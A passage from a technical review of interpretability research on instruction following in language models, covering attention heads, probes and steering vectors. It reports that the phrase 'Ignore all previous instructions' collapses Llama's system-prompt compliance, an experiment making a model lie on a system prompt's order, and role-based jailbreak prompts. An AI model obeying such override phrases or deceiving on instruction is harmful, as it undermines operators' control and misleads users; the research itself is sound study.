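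They also report an asymmetry between the two sets of heads. They built mixed function vectors, using the heads from one kind of prompt and the average outputs from the other. Instruction heads with outputs from example prompts usually worked better than example heads with outputs from instruction prompts. Scores for single heads follow the same pattern in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where instruction heads have an average effect of 0.0037 on example prompts and example heads have an average effect of 0.0019 on instruction prompts. They infer that instruction following draws on heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that example heads are less useful for instructions.

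However, the top heads have larger effects on example prompts in general. A fairer comparison divides each figure by the effect of the heads selected for that kind of prompt. In the same model, instruction heads then have 25 percent of the example heads' effect on example prompts, and example heads have 28 percent of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. In the other three main models, the corresponding figures are 16 to 23 percent and 33 to 50 percent, so the asymmetry reverses. Davidson and colleagues reply that the median head has a larger effect on instruction prompts, but the median head is a poor basis for comparison because it has almost no effect on either kind.

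Adding both function vectors at once usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone. The two vectors might carry different information, or a larger vector might simply work better. To test this, the researchers added the same vector twice. In some models this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from the size of the added vector. Doubling one vector did less well relative to adding both when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, so the two may also carry some complementary information.

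In the base models, the heads that appear only in the instruction set lie several layers deeper, on average, than the example heads. After instruction tuning, the two groups are at almost the same depth. The example heads change little, which suggests that tuning adds a way of processing instructions rather than rebuilding the one for examples.

Function vectors from instructions also work better in tuned models, and base models' trouble following instructions doesn't fully explain the difference. With written instructions, the base OLMo-2 7B reached 82 percent accuracy and the final version 84 percent, yet the base model's function vectors were less effective. The base model must use its instructions in a way that 20 heads capture less well. Davidson and colleagues also added the tuned models' function vectors to the matching base models. Accuracy in three of the base models rose almost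 to the level that the vectors produced in the tuned ones, while the Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. In the three that improved, the later layers could evidently use the vectors before any tuning.

### Recognising the task and finding the answer

A function vector's effect on accuracy doesn't show how its heads help. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish two ways a head might help. When a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, a head might make both labels more likely than all other words, which they call task recognition, or favour the right label over the wrong one, which they call task learning. Their prompts gave the task through eight worked examples, so the results apply only indirectly to written instructions.

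To predict a word, the model takes the dot product of its final state with a vector for that word. Yang, Cho and Inoue score heads by comparing their outputs with these vectors. If $u_y$ is the vector for label $y$, and $\Pi$ projects onto the space that the labels' vectors span, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{TR}(h)=\lVert \Pi a_h\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{TL}(h)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\;a_h\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})}{\lVert \Pi a_h\rVert}$$

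where $y^*$ is the right label. The recognition score is high when a head writes strongly into the space of the labels. The learning score is high when the part of its output in that space points from the wrong labels to the right one.

The researchers tested the two groups by ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring the effect. In Llama 3 8B, they switched off the top 3 percent of each group, about 30 heads, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 percent but accuracy fell by about 30 percent, so the model still usually answered with a valid label but chose the wrong one more often.

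Switching off the recognition heads had little effect when the examples used arbitrary labels such as "0" and "1" instead of the labels the researchers had used to find those heads. This supports the idea that the two groups do separate jobs, but it also means a model may have no single set of heads for recognising every kind of task.

Recognition heads were in later layers than learning heads. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that permitted answers rose in their models' predictions before the models chose among them. The scoring may explain some of the difference. The learning score is a ratio, so a head with a very weak output can rank highly if that output points in the right direction. An early head could therefore count as a top learning head without having much effect on which answer the model chooses.

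One of their tests did use a written instruction, to write a positive or negative film review of no more than 30 words. The researchers collected the outputs of each group of heads from prompts with examples and added them to prompts without any. A judge model then rated the reviews for sentiment and coherence. Outputs from the learning heads improved the ratings most, whereas the recognition heads had been more effective in classification. So which heads matter depends on the kind of answer as well as the task. An instruction like "Always answer in French" limits which words the model can use, as a set of labels does, but the model must still compose the answer. Neither experiment is therefore enough to predict which heads the model would need to follow it.

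### Choosing between a picture and a text

*Instruction Anchor* examines written instructions in more detail, in models that take both images and text. Each of its 2,000 prompts contains a picture and a passage that support different answers to a question, and an instruction about which source to trust, such as "You should follow the textual context rather than the visual content." Under that instruction, if the picture showed a red bus and the passage described a blue one, the right answer would be "blue".

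To trace how the answer gets from its source to the output, the researchers used masks to cut the attention paths between chosen groups of tokens. They did this in three neighbouring layers at a time, and moved this window up the stack. They then compared the probabilities of the two sources' answers before and after the cut:

$$I=\operatorname{sign}\!\big[\tilde P(Y_p)-P(Y_p)\big]\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\Vert\,\tilde P\big)$$

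$P$ and $\tilde P$ are the probabilities before and after the cut, rescaled to cover only these answers, and $Y_p$ is the set of answers that comply with the instruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities changed, and the sign of $I$ shows whether compliant answers became more or less likely. If there are only two answers, a cut that lowers the compliant one from 90 to 50 percent gives an $I$ of about −0.37, and a cut that lowers it from 90 to 85 percent gives about −0.01.

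In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, cutting the path from the trusted source to the instruction's tokens shifted the answer strongly towards the wrong source, while cutting the path from the trusted source to the generated tokens changed little. This is the main evidence that the instruction's tokens relay information from the source to the generated tokens. A system prompt at the start of a conversation cannot do this, because causal masking prevents its tokens from attending to later ones.

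The instruction's tokens are also close to the answer, so they might relay information only because of their position. To check, the researchers separated the words about which source to trust from a nearby request for a one-word answer. Cutting the path to the format request had minimal effect whichever came first, so the meaning of the tokens matters, not just their position.

They also tried the cuts on a longer task, describing a picture in the presence of a misleading text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they cut paths in layers 14 to 16 only, and scored the captions by their similarity to human ones:

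| Path cut from the picture | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| To the misleading text | 19.6 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| To the generated tokens | 20.0 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| To the instruction | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The collapse in the last row shows how much the caption depends on this relay. It doesn't specifically show a loss of instruction following, because the cut also removes information about the picture, and the model might have described the misleading text or written nothing sensible.

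To see when the model selects a source, the researchers applied its final prediction step to the intermediate states of the instruction's tokens. In successful cases, the compliant answer scored higher than its rival about half the time in the shallow layers, the rate expected by chance, and more than 95 percent of the time in deeper ones. Attention in the shallow layers raised both answers about equally. In deeper layers, it raised the compliant answer more than its rival, even when the model eventually failed. The MLPs had no such consistent effect.

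*Instruction Anchor* describes this as a change from buffering to arbitration, in which shallow layers pass on information from both sources and deep layers select one. Its "deep" layers overlap with those usually called the middle layers. Layers 14 to 16, which path-cutting identified as critical, are just past the halfway point of a 28-layer language model. The selection may continue into the last quarter of the layers. The method for detecting it is also biased toward late layers, because it can identify an answer only once the internal state resembles a final prediction.

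### Blocking and amplifying the selected heads

The same measure identifies the heads that determine the choice. For each head, the researchers added its output to the state of the instruction's tokens and calculated how much this increased the compliant answer's lead over its rival. Only a few heads in the deeper layers had a strong effect. The heads for instructions to rely on the text were mostly different from those for instructions to rely on the picture. The two top-40 lists shared five heads, all of which ranked in the top ten.

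The researchers then set the selected heads' outputs to zero at the instruction's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only prompts on which the model had originally complied. Blocking the top 40 heads for trusting the text lowered compliance by around 60 percent, while blocking 40 random heads had minimal effect. The abstract describes these as 5 percent of "the identified heads", but 40 is about 5 percent of all the heads in the model. Blocking only the five heads common to both lists changed almost nothing, which suggests that the specialised heads matter too, although blocking fewer heads could also explain the smaller effect.

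Multiplying the outputs of the top 30 heads restored compliance in up to about 60 percent of cases on prompts where the model had trusted the wrong source every time. Amplifying random heads had a much smaller effect. The multiplier has to be moderate, because compliance fell to nearly zero with a multiplier of 18.

The random-head controls are essential because of how the prompts were chosen. If a model complies on every test prompt, any disturbance can only lower its score, and if it fails on every one, any disturbance can only raise it. Intervening on random heads changed the scores much less, so disturbance alone can't explain the results. The success of amplification also suggests that in many failures the heads favoured the right source, but too weakly to decide the answer.

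### Telling a model to lie

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied an instruction in the system prompt by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were true or false. For the statement "Antananarivo is a name of a country," the model answers "False" with an ordinary system prompt and "True" with one that tells it to lie.

The researchers recorded each head's average output when the model was lying and inserted it into runs where the model was honest. They measured how much the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers changed, relative to its original size. The experiment covered 20 ways of telling the model to lie, with up to 100 statements for each. Most heads had little or no effect on their own. The strongest were in layers 13 to 15 of 32, counting from 0. Inserting the outputs of a handful of the top heads together produced most of the effect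 of inserting up to 30, while using the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

Because the inserted outputs are averages, they probably carry a general signal to give a false answer rather than the answer to a particular statement. The heads also seem to act on knowledge that the model has already retrieved. In early layers, the direction that separates true statements from false ones is the same whether the model is honest or lying. From about layer 9, the direction in the lying model starts to turn away from the one in the honest model, and by the later layers the two are almost opposite. Inserting the top heads' outputs into an honest run also made its direction turn.

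This is some of the best evidence that middle-layer heads carry a system prompt's effect, and the depth agrees well with the task-recognition point that Sia and colleagues found for translation in Llama 3.1 8B. But attention at these depths isn't used only for instructions, since Llama 3 8B also needed it up to about the same depth to do the sums in Yan's study. The middle layers may simply be where attention moves any needed information from the prompt to the last token.

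The experiment also provides only limited evidence about how models obey a system prompt. It tested one instruction and one-word answers, and it measured the effect on true-or-false answers but not on other abilities. It showed that the heads' outputs are enough to move an honest model towards lying, but not that a model told to lie needs those heads.

### Where the ability sits and where the signal passes

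A head can be important for an instruction because the model learned to follow the instruction in that head, or only because the head collects a signal that earlier components produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases by copying learned weights, rather than internal states, from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They copy the weights of a single head or MLP neuron and give both models the same prompt.

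To judge the result, they first average the difference between the tuned model's states with and without an instruction, at a chosen layer and position. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the presence of an instruction. They then measure how closely a model's state matches $v$, and how much of the gap between the two models a component $c$ closes:

$$E_w(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

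$F$ is the similarity to $v$, and $M_{\text{base}}^{c}$ is the base model with component $c$'s weights copied from the tuned model. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one head's weights, copying that head closes a quarter of the gap. For comparison, the researchers also copy the component's output instead of its weights.

Their results suggest that the learned weights that do most to produce the instruction signal are in shallow layers, that heads in the middle layers gather the signal and pass it on, and that later components turn it into text. This would explain why middle-layer heads stand out when researchers patch outputs, even if much of what the model learned in tuning is in shallower layers.

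However, part of the sequence follows from the design, because a component above the chosen layer can't affect the state there and so can't count as a source. The score also measures movement towards an internal direction, not compliance with an instruction. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. Changes to the keys and values could also matter, since they determine what a head finds in the instruction and what it copies.

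### Do the heads serve only instructions?

If researchers select heads because they affect a behaviour, blocking those heads will affect that behaviour. The heads are specific to instructions only if the model keeps its other abilities without them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Removing them harms many unrelated tasks and often makes the model repeat itself or produce degenerate text, so these heads are not specific to instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of them attends almost entirely to the token that marks the start of the text. Without this head, the model might ignore its system prompt, but it would also do badly at unrelated tasks.

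*Instruction Anchor* did test other abilities after blocking its selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Heads blocked | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | Captions (CIDEr) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.10 | 28.4 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 62.95 | 28.0 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| 20 | 63.26 | 26.9 | 67.8 | 65.7 |
| 30 | 63.32 | 28.5 | 66.9 | 65.3 |

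With 30 heads blocked, knowledge scores fell by 1.4 points and visual test scores hardly changed, so the damage was selective. It may be slightly less selective than it looks, because the ability tests stop at 30 heads, while compliance fell by around 60 percent with 40 blocked. The researchers also blocked the heads only at the instruction's tokens, so the heads could still work everywhere else.

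Blocking these heads lowered the IFEval score by only 1.1 points, which complicates the larger claim about instruction following. The model often lost track of which source to trust, but it followed rules about length, format and wording almost as well as before. These heads are specific to one kind of instruction, so we can infer little from blocking them about how well the model would follow a rule such as "Always answer in French".

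Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested more directly whether a model can lose one ability and keep another. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates without changing the model's weights. To find the heads that matter for a task, they trained the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open both times, interferes if the gate stays closed both times, and is irrelevant if the gate follows the pressure.

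Another version of the method trained the gates to stop a model from following written instructions while leaving it able to learn the same tasks from examples. In one comparison, accuracy with instructions fell from 98 to 0 percent, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98 to 92 percent. Gates trained to do the reverse were much less selective. They reduced accuracy with examples from 98 to 0 percent, but also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 percent.

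So a model can lose the ability to use instructions and still be able to do the task. The second result suggests that following instructions depends on much of what learning from examples requires, plus something more. This fits the corrected comparison of Davidson and colleagues' scores, in which example heads usually kept a larger share of their usefulness on instruction prompts than instruction heads did on example prompts. But the training deliberately protected the ability to learn from examples, so it shows only that some setting of the gates can separate the two abilities. It doesn't show that damage to the same heads would spare knowledge or fluency, which the training did not protect.

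Nam and colleagues also found that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. They repeated the training from ten random starting points. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5 percent of heads helped with questions about syntax in at least one run, but only 1.4 percent did so in every run. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0 and 25.3 percent. A model can apparently do the same task with many different combinations of heads. If the same is true of instructions, a list of the top 20 or 40 heads describes only one of the combinations that work. A model might then still follow an instruction after losing several of those heads, because others can replace them.

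## Reading and steering a model's compliance from its middle layers

A model may not follow an instruction even when information from it reaches the answer, for example when a user asks for the opposite of what the system prompt requires. To study this, researchers train classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether it will comply. They then push those states towards compliance and check whether the replies change. Middle-layer states often predict compliance well, but the direction that predicts it best can work poorly for steering.

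### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream in layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt, the probe estimates the probability that the model will comply as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_\ell+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to prompts with known outcomes, then test the probe on other prompts. The weights also define a direction, and states further along it get higher estimates.

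Steering adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model generates its reply:

$$h_\ell'=h_\ell+\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector can be the probe's $w$ or a difference in means, which needs no trained probe. In the pasta example, a researcher would record the state for many questions with and without "Always answer in French" and average the differences. If adding the result to the state for a question without an instruction produces a French answer, the later layers can use the vector.

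Successful steering shows only that the change affects the reply. The model may not normally make that change itself, just as it may not use the information that a successful probe finds.

### Predicting compliance before the reply begins

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, combined five types of instruction from IFEval with the same 100 tasks. The instructions told the model, for example, to include certain keywords, avoid others or end with a set sentence. The researchers trained probes on the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On tasks that the probes had not seen, they reached these AUROCs:

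| Model | Layer 14 of 32 (16 of 40 for 13B) | Layer 26 of 32 (32 of 40) | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Heo and colleagues call the first column "early layers" and the second "middle layers", but by the usual definition these are middle and late layers, respectively. Their finding that the "early" layers do slightly better therefore favours middle layers in the usual sense, although they tested nothing below layer 14.

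The probes failed on new types of instruction, so they had not detected a general signal of compliance. When the researchers trained them on four types and tested them on the fifth, the average AUROC at layer 14 or 16 was between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Training on a wider set of 25 types gave similar results.

Heo and colleagues' probe may detect the type of instruction rather than whether the model will follow it. The researchers appear to have pooled the five instruction types when they tested new tasks, and a model follows some types more reliably than others. If it followed one type 90 percent of the time and another 30 percent, a probe that recognised only the type would have an AUROC of 0.81, but it would be useless on a type it had never seen. The researchers also found that rewording a prompt moved the model's state along the probe's direction more than simplifying the instruction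 or choosing a more familiar task did.

Steering along this direction raised instruction-following rates from 57–71 percent to 59–74 percent, a gain of 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered them. But the researchers steered in the top layer, so the result isn't evidence about the middle layers. A change in the top layer directly affects only the choice of the next token, and affects the rest of the reply only through the words the model has already written.

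Outcomes other than instruction following can also be predicted from a model's hidden states before it responds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. When a linear probe fails, that doesn't show that the information is missing. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would succeed after long reasoning with an AUROC of only 0.64, but a small neural network reached 0.76.

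*The System Prompt Illusion* gives a more direct reason not to assume that a model uses a prompt just because probes can read it from the model's states. Its probes could read even the prompts that barely changed those states, but the depth of the change had a correlation of 0.761 with the size of the prompt's effect on behaviour.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of instructions that a model can't follow together, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. With 50 tasks, five wordings for each side and several controls, this made 114,800 prompts per model. Short programs checked which instruction each reply followed.

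System compliance is the share of replies that follow the system prompt's instruction instead of the user's conflicting one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.96 across eight models. Every model followed the instructions at least 94 percent of the time when nothing conflicted with them, so the instructions themselves were not too hard.

The order of the instructions could also affect the result, so the researchers put both into the user's message as a control. They then calculated how much more often a model followed an instruction when it was in the system prompt:

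| Model | Effect of using the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

In the last three models, moving an instruction to the system prompt weakened it. Gemma 3 showed no effect because its chat template merges the system prompt into the user's message. Size matters within the Gemma 4 family, but it can't explain the whole table, since the largest model is near the bottom.

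The effect of the conflict's wording also varied widely between models. When the user's message began with "Ignore all previous instructions", system compliance in both Llama models fell to 0.02 or less. The models at the top of the table showed no comparable drop. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised compliance by 0.27 in gpt-oss-20b but hardly at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reading which side will win

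Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt least, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose it for their main probing experiments. They took equal numbers of replies that followed each side and used three methods to find a direction that separated the model's states for the two groups at the last token of the prompt. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average states before the two outcomes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states within each outcome. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5.

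| Method | Direction | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $\mu_+-\mu_-$ | 0.81 | 14 of 32 |
| Logistic regression | Fitted weights $w$ | 0.92 | 20 of 32 |
| Mass-mean probe | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ | 0.97 | 26 of 32 |

With the same model and prompts, changing the method moves the best layer from 44 to 81 percent of the model's depth. The layer where a probe performs best is therefore weak evidence of where the model resolves the conflict.

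A classifier that used only surface features (the pair of instructions, their order and the two styles of wording) reached 0.80. The researchers conclude that the best probe adds 17 points to what these features explain.

That gap is probably too large. The surface classifier added one fixed contribution for each pair of instructions and another for their order, so it couldn't represent a preference for plain English over JSON, which favours the system prompt in one order and the user in the other. The internal state contains information about both instructions and where they appeared, so a probe can pick up this pattern without detecting any process that resolves the conflict. A baseline with a separate contribution for every combination of pair and order would be fairer.

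Results from two other models strengthen this doubt. Probes trained and tested at the same position were accurate, apparently even at the end of the system prompt. Causal masking prevents the user's message from affecting the state there, so that state cannot reflect how the model resolved the conflict. It can only reflect the system prompt's instruction and wording, which may predict the outcome fairly well by themselves.

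The two models were Qwen2.5-7B, with a peak accuracy of 0.951 at layer 19 of 28, and gpt-oss-20b, with 0.930 at layer 15 of 24. Surface features gave accuracies of 0.750 and 0.770. Qwen's peak came at the last token of the reply, after the model had written its answer, and gpt-oss's came at the first, so neither result is a prediction from the prompt alone. Probes trained on one category of conflict also did poorly on others, with average accuracies of 0.50 and 0.56. Heo and colleagues' probes similarly failed on new types of instruction.

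Zeng's earlier study of the same Llama model, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), found that probe accuracy rose steeply until about layer 10 of 32. The AUROC exceeded 0.89, but Zeng pooled three outcomes with unequal frequencies. If 80 percent of replies followed one side and the other two outcomes made up 10 percent each, a classifier that ignored the prompt would have a pooled AUROC of 0.85.

Zeng also calculated how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through attention, to the score of the first word of the reply. In 26 percent of conflicts between system prompt and user, the two instructions pushed this score in opposite directions, and the system prompt won only 11 percent of these cases. When the user's message instead attributed one instruction to a large majority of professionals and the other to a minority, the majority's instruction won 72 percent of the cases in which the two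 pushed in opposite directions. Llama could evidently favour one instruction over another, but the system role had little such effect. The calculation sums contributions over all layers and covers only the direct route from an instruction to the first word.

### Pushing Llama towards its system prompt

Zeng tried to use the majority effect to strengthen the system prompt. The steering vector was the average state in majority conflicts minus the average state in system-prompt conflicts, both taken from the MLP output of layer 12. Steering changed the replies, but not consistently in the system prompt's favour. In one test, the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user asked for it fewer than twice. Strong steering produced 20 uses, which satisfied the system prompt. When the instructions were reversed, so that the system prompt required fewer than two uses, the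 same steering produced 339.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following whichever role gave the instruction. The 339 uses came from a phrase that the model repeated endlessly, so the output may have met that one instruction only because the vector damaged the text. Random vectors of the same length also shortened replies in a test with conflicting word limits. In a milder case, the system prompt allowed only French and the user demanded an English blog post. Without steering, Llama apologised in English and then wrote the post in French. With weak steering, it wrote in English that it could respond only in French.

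Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success at the same depth. They trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each of four conflicts, which concerned JSON, lists, tense and the opening word. They then averaged the four directions $\theta^{(c)}$ and rescaled the result to length 1:

$$v=\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta^{(c)}}{\left\lVert\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta^{(c)}\right\rVert}$$

Adding this vector at layer 12 of 32 raised system compliance from 0.132 to 0.395 at strength 5 and 0.530 at strength 7. By strength 10, the model was repeating itself badly. The scores include only replies that a filter accepted as genuine text. Without the filter, one of the other directions would have scored 0.276 even though 98.3 percent of its replies were repetition loops.

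At strength 5, the four separate probe directions reached only 0.11 to 0.26. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together also steered less well than the average, although the two directions were similar. The researchers think that conflicts with the largest differences between outcomes dominated the joint probe. These comparisons make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of this size would have worked. But the test used the same four conflicts that supplied the directions, so it doesn't show that the vector would make the model more likely to follow the system prompt in the other 37 conflicts.

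### Why the most accurate direction steered poorly

The mass-mean probe also separated the two outcomes best at layer 12, but steering along its direction raised system compliance only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

The reason probably lies in $\Sigma^{-1}$, which favours coordinates that vary little within each outcome. Suppose the outcomes differ by 2 units in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.1 units in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the outcomes better, by two standard deviations instead of one. If the coordinates are independent, the method divides each difference by its variance:

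$$\frac{2}{2^2}=0.5,\qquad \frac{0.1}{0.05^2}=40$$

The direction therefore points almost entirely along the second coordinate. A push of 1 unit moves the state by 20 standard deviations in that coordinate and hardly changes the first. If the later layers rely mainly on the first coordinate, the push has little useful effect. The push also produces a state unlike any that occurred in training, which could explain the broken replies.

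A direction can predict the outcome reliably enough to make a good probe but still steer poorly, because steering requires changing something that later layers use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mass-mean direction was almost perpendicular to the plain difference in means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report steering with the difference in means, the usual choice.

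### The two conflicts that didn't move

Each of the four conflicts had two versions, with the system prompt and the user swapping instructions, which made eight cases. In six of them, compliance with the system prompt exceeded 0.65 at the best steering strength. It stayed at its minimum when the system prompt required JSON and the user wanted plain English, and when the system prompt required the past tense and the user wanted the present. When the instructions in these two cases were swapped, compliance reached 0.85 and 0.95. The diagram that introduces the method shows a steered model switching to valid JSON, although steering generally failed in that case.

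In both pairs, the vector worked only when the system prompt asked for what Llama would probably write anyway. It may have weakened the user's instruction without strengthening the system prompt's, so that the model defaulted to plain English and the present tense. The other two pairs, lists and opening words, count against this as a complete explanation, because compliance was high in both orders, which a fixed preference for one format can't produce. The vector has some effect on which instruction the model follows, but it doesn't make the model obey system prompts in general.

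The case-by-case scores also need some caution. The tense checker looked only for past-tense verbs, so it counted replies in the future tense as present. One steered reply to a question about saving money began "You will not be able to find any practical ways" and passed. Also, if six cases did score that high, a simple average of all eight would be at least 0.59, not 0.530. The filter could explain the lower figure if it discarded more replies from the cases that responded to steering. In that case, part of the gain would have come with more broken text.

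### Vectors for single instructions

Steering towards one particular instruction avoids the problem of deciding who should win. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a difference in means for each instruction and rescaled it to a unit vector $u_\ell$. At each token, they chose the strength that would bring the state to its usual value under that instruction:

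$$c=\bar z-h_\ell\cdot u_\ell$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $h_\ell^+\cdot u_\ell$ over prompts $h_\ell^+$ that contain the instruction. A state that already matches the instruction therefore gets almost no push.

Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters followed instructions about format and language about 10 percent of the time by chance, when the prompt didn't mention the instruction. Steering raised this to about 30 percent. When the prompt included the instruction, the models complied 60 to 90 percent of the time, and steering clearly improved two of the four. The vectors thus carry part of an instruction, but steering with them is much less effective than putting the instruction in the prompt.

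The researchers selected a layer for each instruction by testing several. These are some of their choices for prompts without a written instruction:

| Instruction | Phi-3 (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32) | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Gemma 2 9B (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 16 | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Answer in Russian | 16 | 18 | 15 | 22 |
| Lowercase only | 18 | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| Capitals only | 28 | 28 | 11 | 28 |
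| No commas | 10 | 14 | 11 | 22 |
| Quotation marks around the reply | 26 | None | 11 | 34 |

Language instructions fit the middle-layer account well, with most of the selected layers near the midpoint, but format instructions do not. Across all tests, the selected layers ranged from 5 to 34, and for some instructions no layer helped. The selected layer could also change when the instruction was in the prompt. For the lowercase instruction, it moved from 18 to 30 in Phi-3 and from 18 to 6 in Mistral.

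Some of this scatter is probably noise. The validation set had only eight prompts for each format instruction, and when several layers tied, the researchers chose the earliest. They also rejected layers that produced repetitive text, so the choice of layer depended on fluency as well as the strength of the instruction.

Other results show what the vectors contain. Adding a vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely to appear, presumably because the state at the end of such an instruction is largely about the word itself. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better. A vector for brevity shortened the output gradually as its strength increased, with one film plot going from 324 words at strength 0 to 23 at strength 40. But a vector for ending with a required sentence worked poorly, because the average over many examples no longer specified which sentence.

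### Roles and the Assistant Axis

A role in the system prompt is a standing instruction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such roles in three larger models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the residual stream over the reply tokens, mainly in each model's middle layer. The Assistant Axis is the model's average state as its usual assistant minus its average state across the roles it fully adopted.

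Steering at a middle layer changed how fully the models accepted a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made models less likely to follow system prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers. This is some of the best evidence that a middle-layer state affects compliance with a standing instruction, because a role shapes the whole reply rather than one word.

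The researchers also followed the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, and moved away from it in emotional conversations and discussions about the model's own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change since the previous reply. Position therefore depended more on the current request than on the model's position a turn earlier, which fits poorly with a gradual, steady loss. However, these conversations had no system prompt, so the models were drifting from behavior learned in training rather than from an instruction in the context.

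To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the state's position along the axis $v$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

A state below the minimum $\tau$ moves up to $\tau$, and a state above it doesn't change. Applying this minimum reduced harmful replies to the role-based attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests including IFEval and MMLU Pro, a difficult test of knowledge. A model can therefore become less willing to act on a harmful role and still follow instructions about length and format.

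The method worked best in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, and the researchers had to apply it in several neighbouring layers at once. Both ranges start at about 70 percent of depth, so although the researchers could read and steer the role at the midpoint, they stabilised it best in later layers.

### How much the model matters

Most steering studies use only a few models, which can make a method look more dependable than it is. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied function vectors and task vectors, a related method that replaces the whole state in one layer with a state from a prompt that shows worked examples. The tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals and single-word translations.

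The researchers counted how often a vector restored at least 90 percent of the accuracy that a model reached with five examples. Function vectors with standard settings did so in 20 percent of model-task combinations. Searching over the number of heads and the vector's strength raised this to 52 percent. Task vectors did so in 35 percent. These figures already use the best layer for each combination, which varied widely between models and tasks. Some models didn't respond at any layer. Translation from English into another language, the task closest to the pasta example, was among the hardest to steer with function vectors.

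These tests used examples to present tasks, so the exact percentages don't apply to written instructions. The tests still show that success in one or two models is weak evidence about transformers in general. That caveat applies to the main result on steering towards the system prompt, which comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone.

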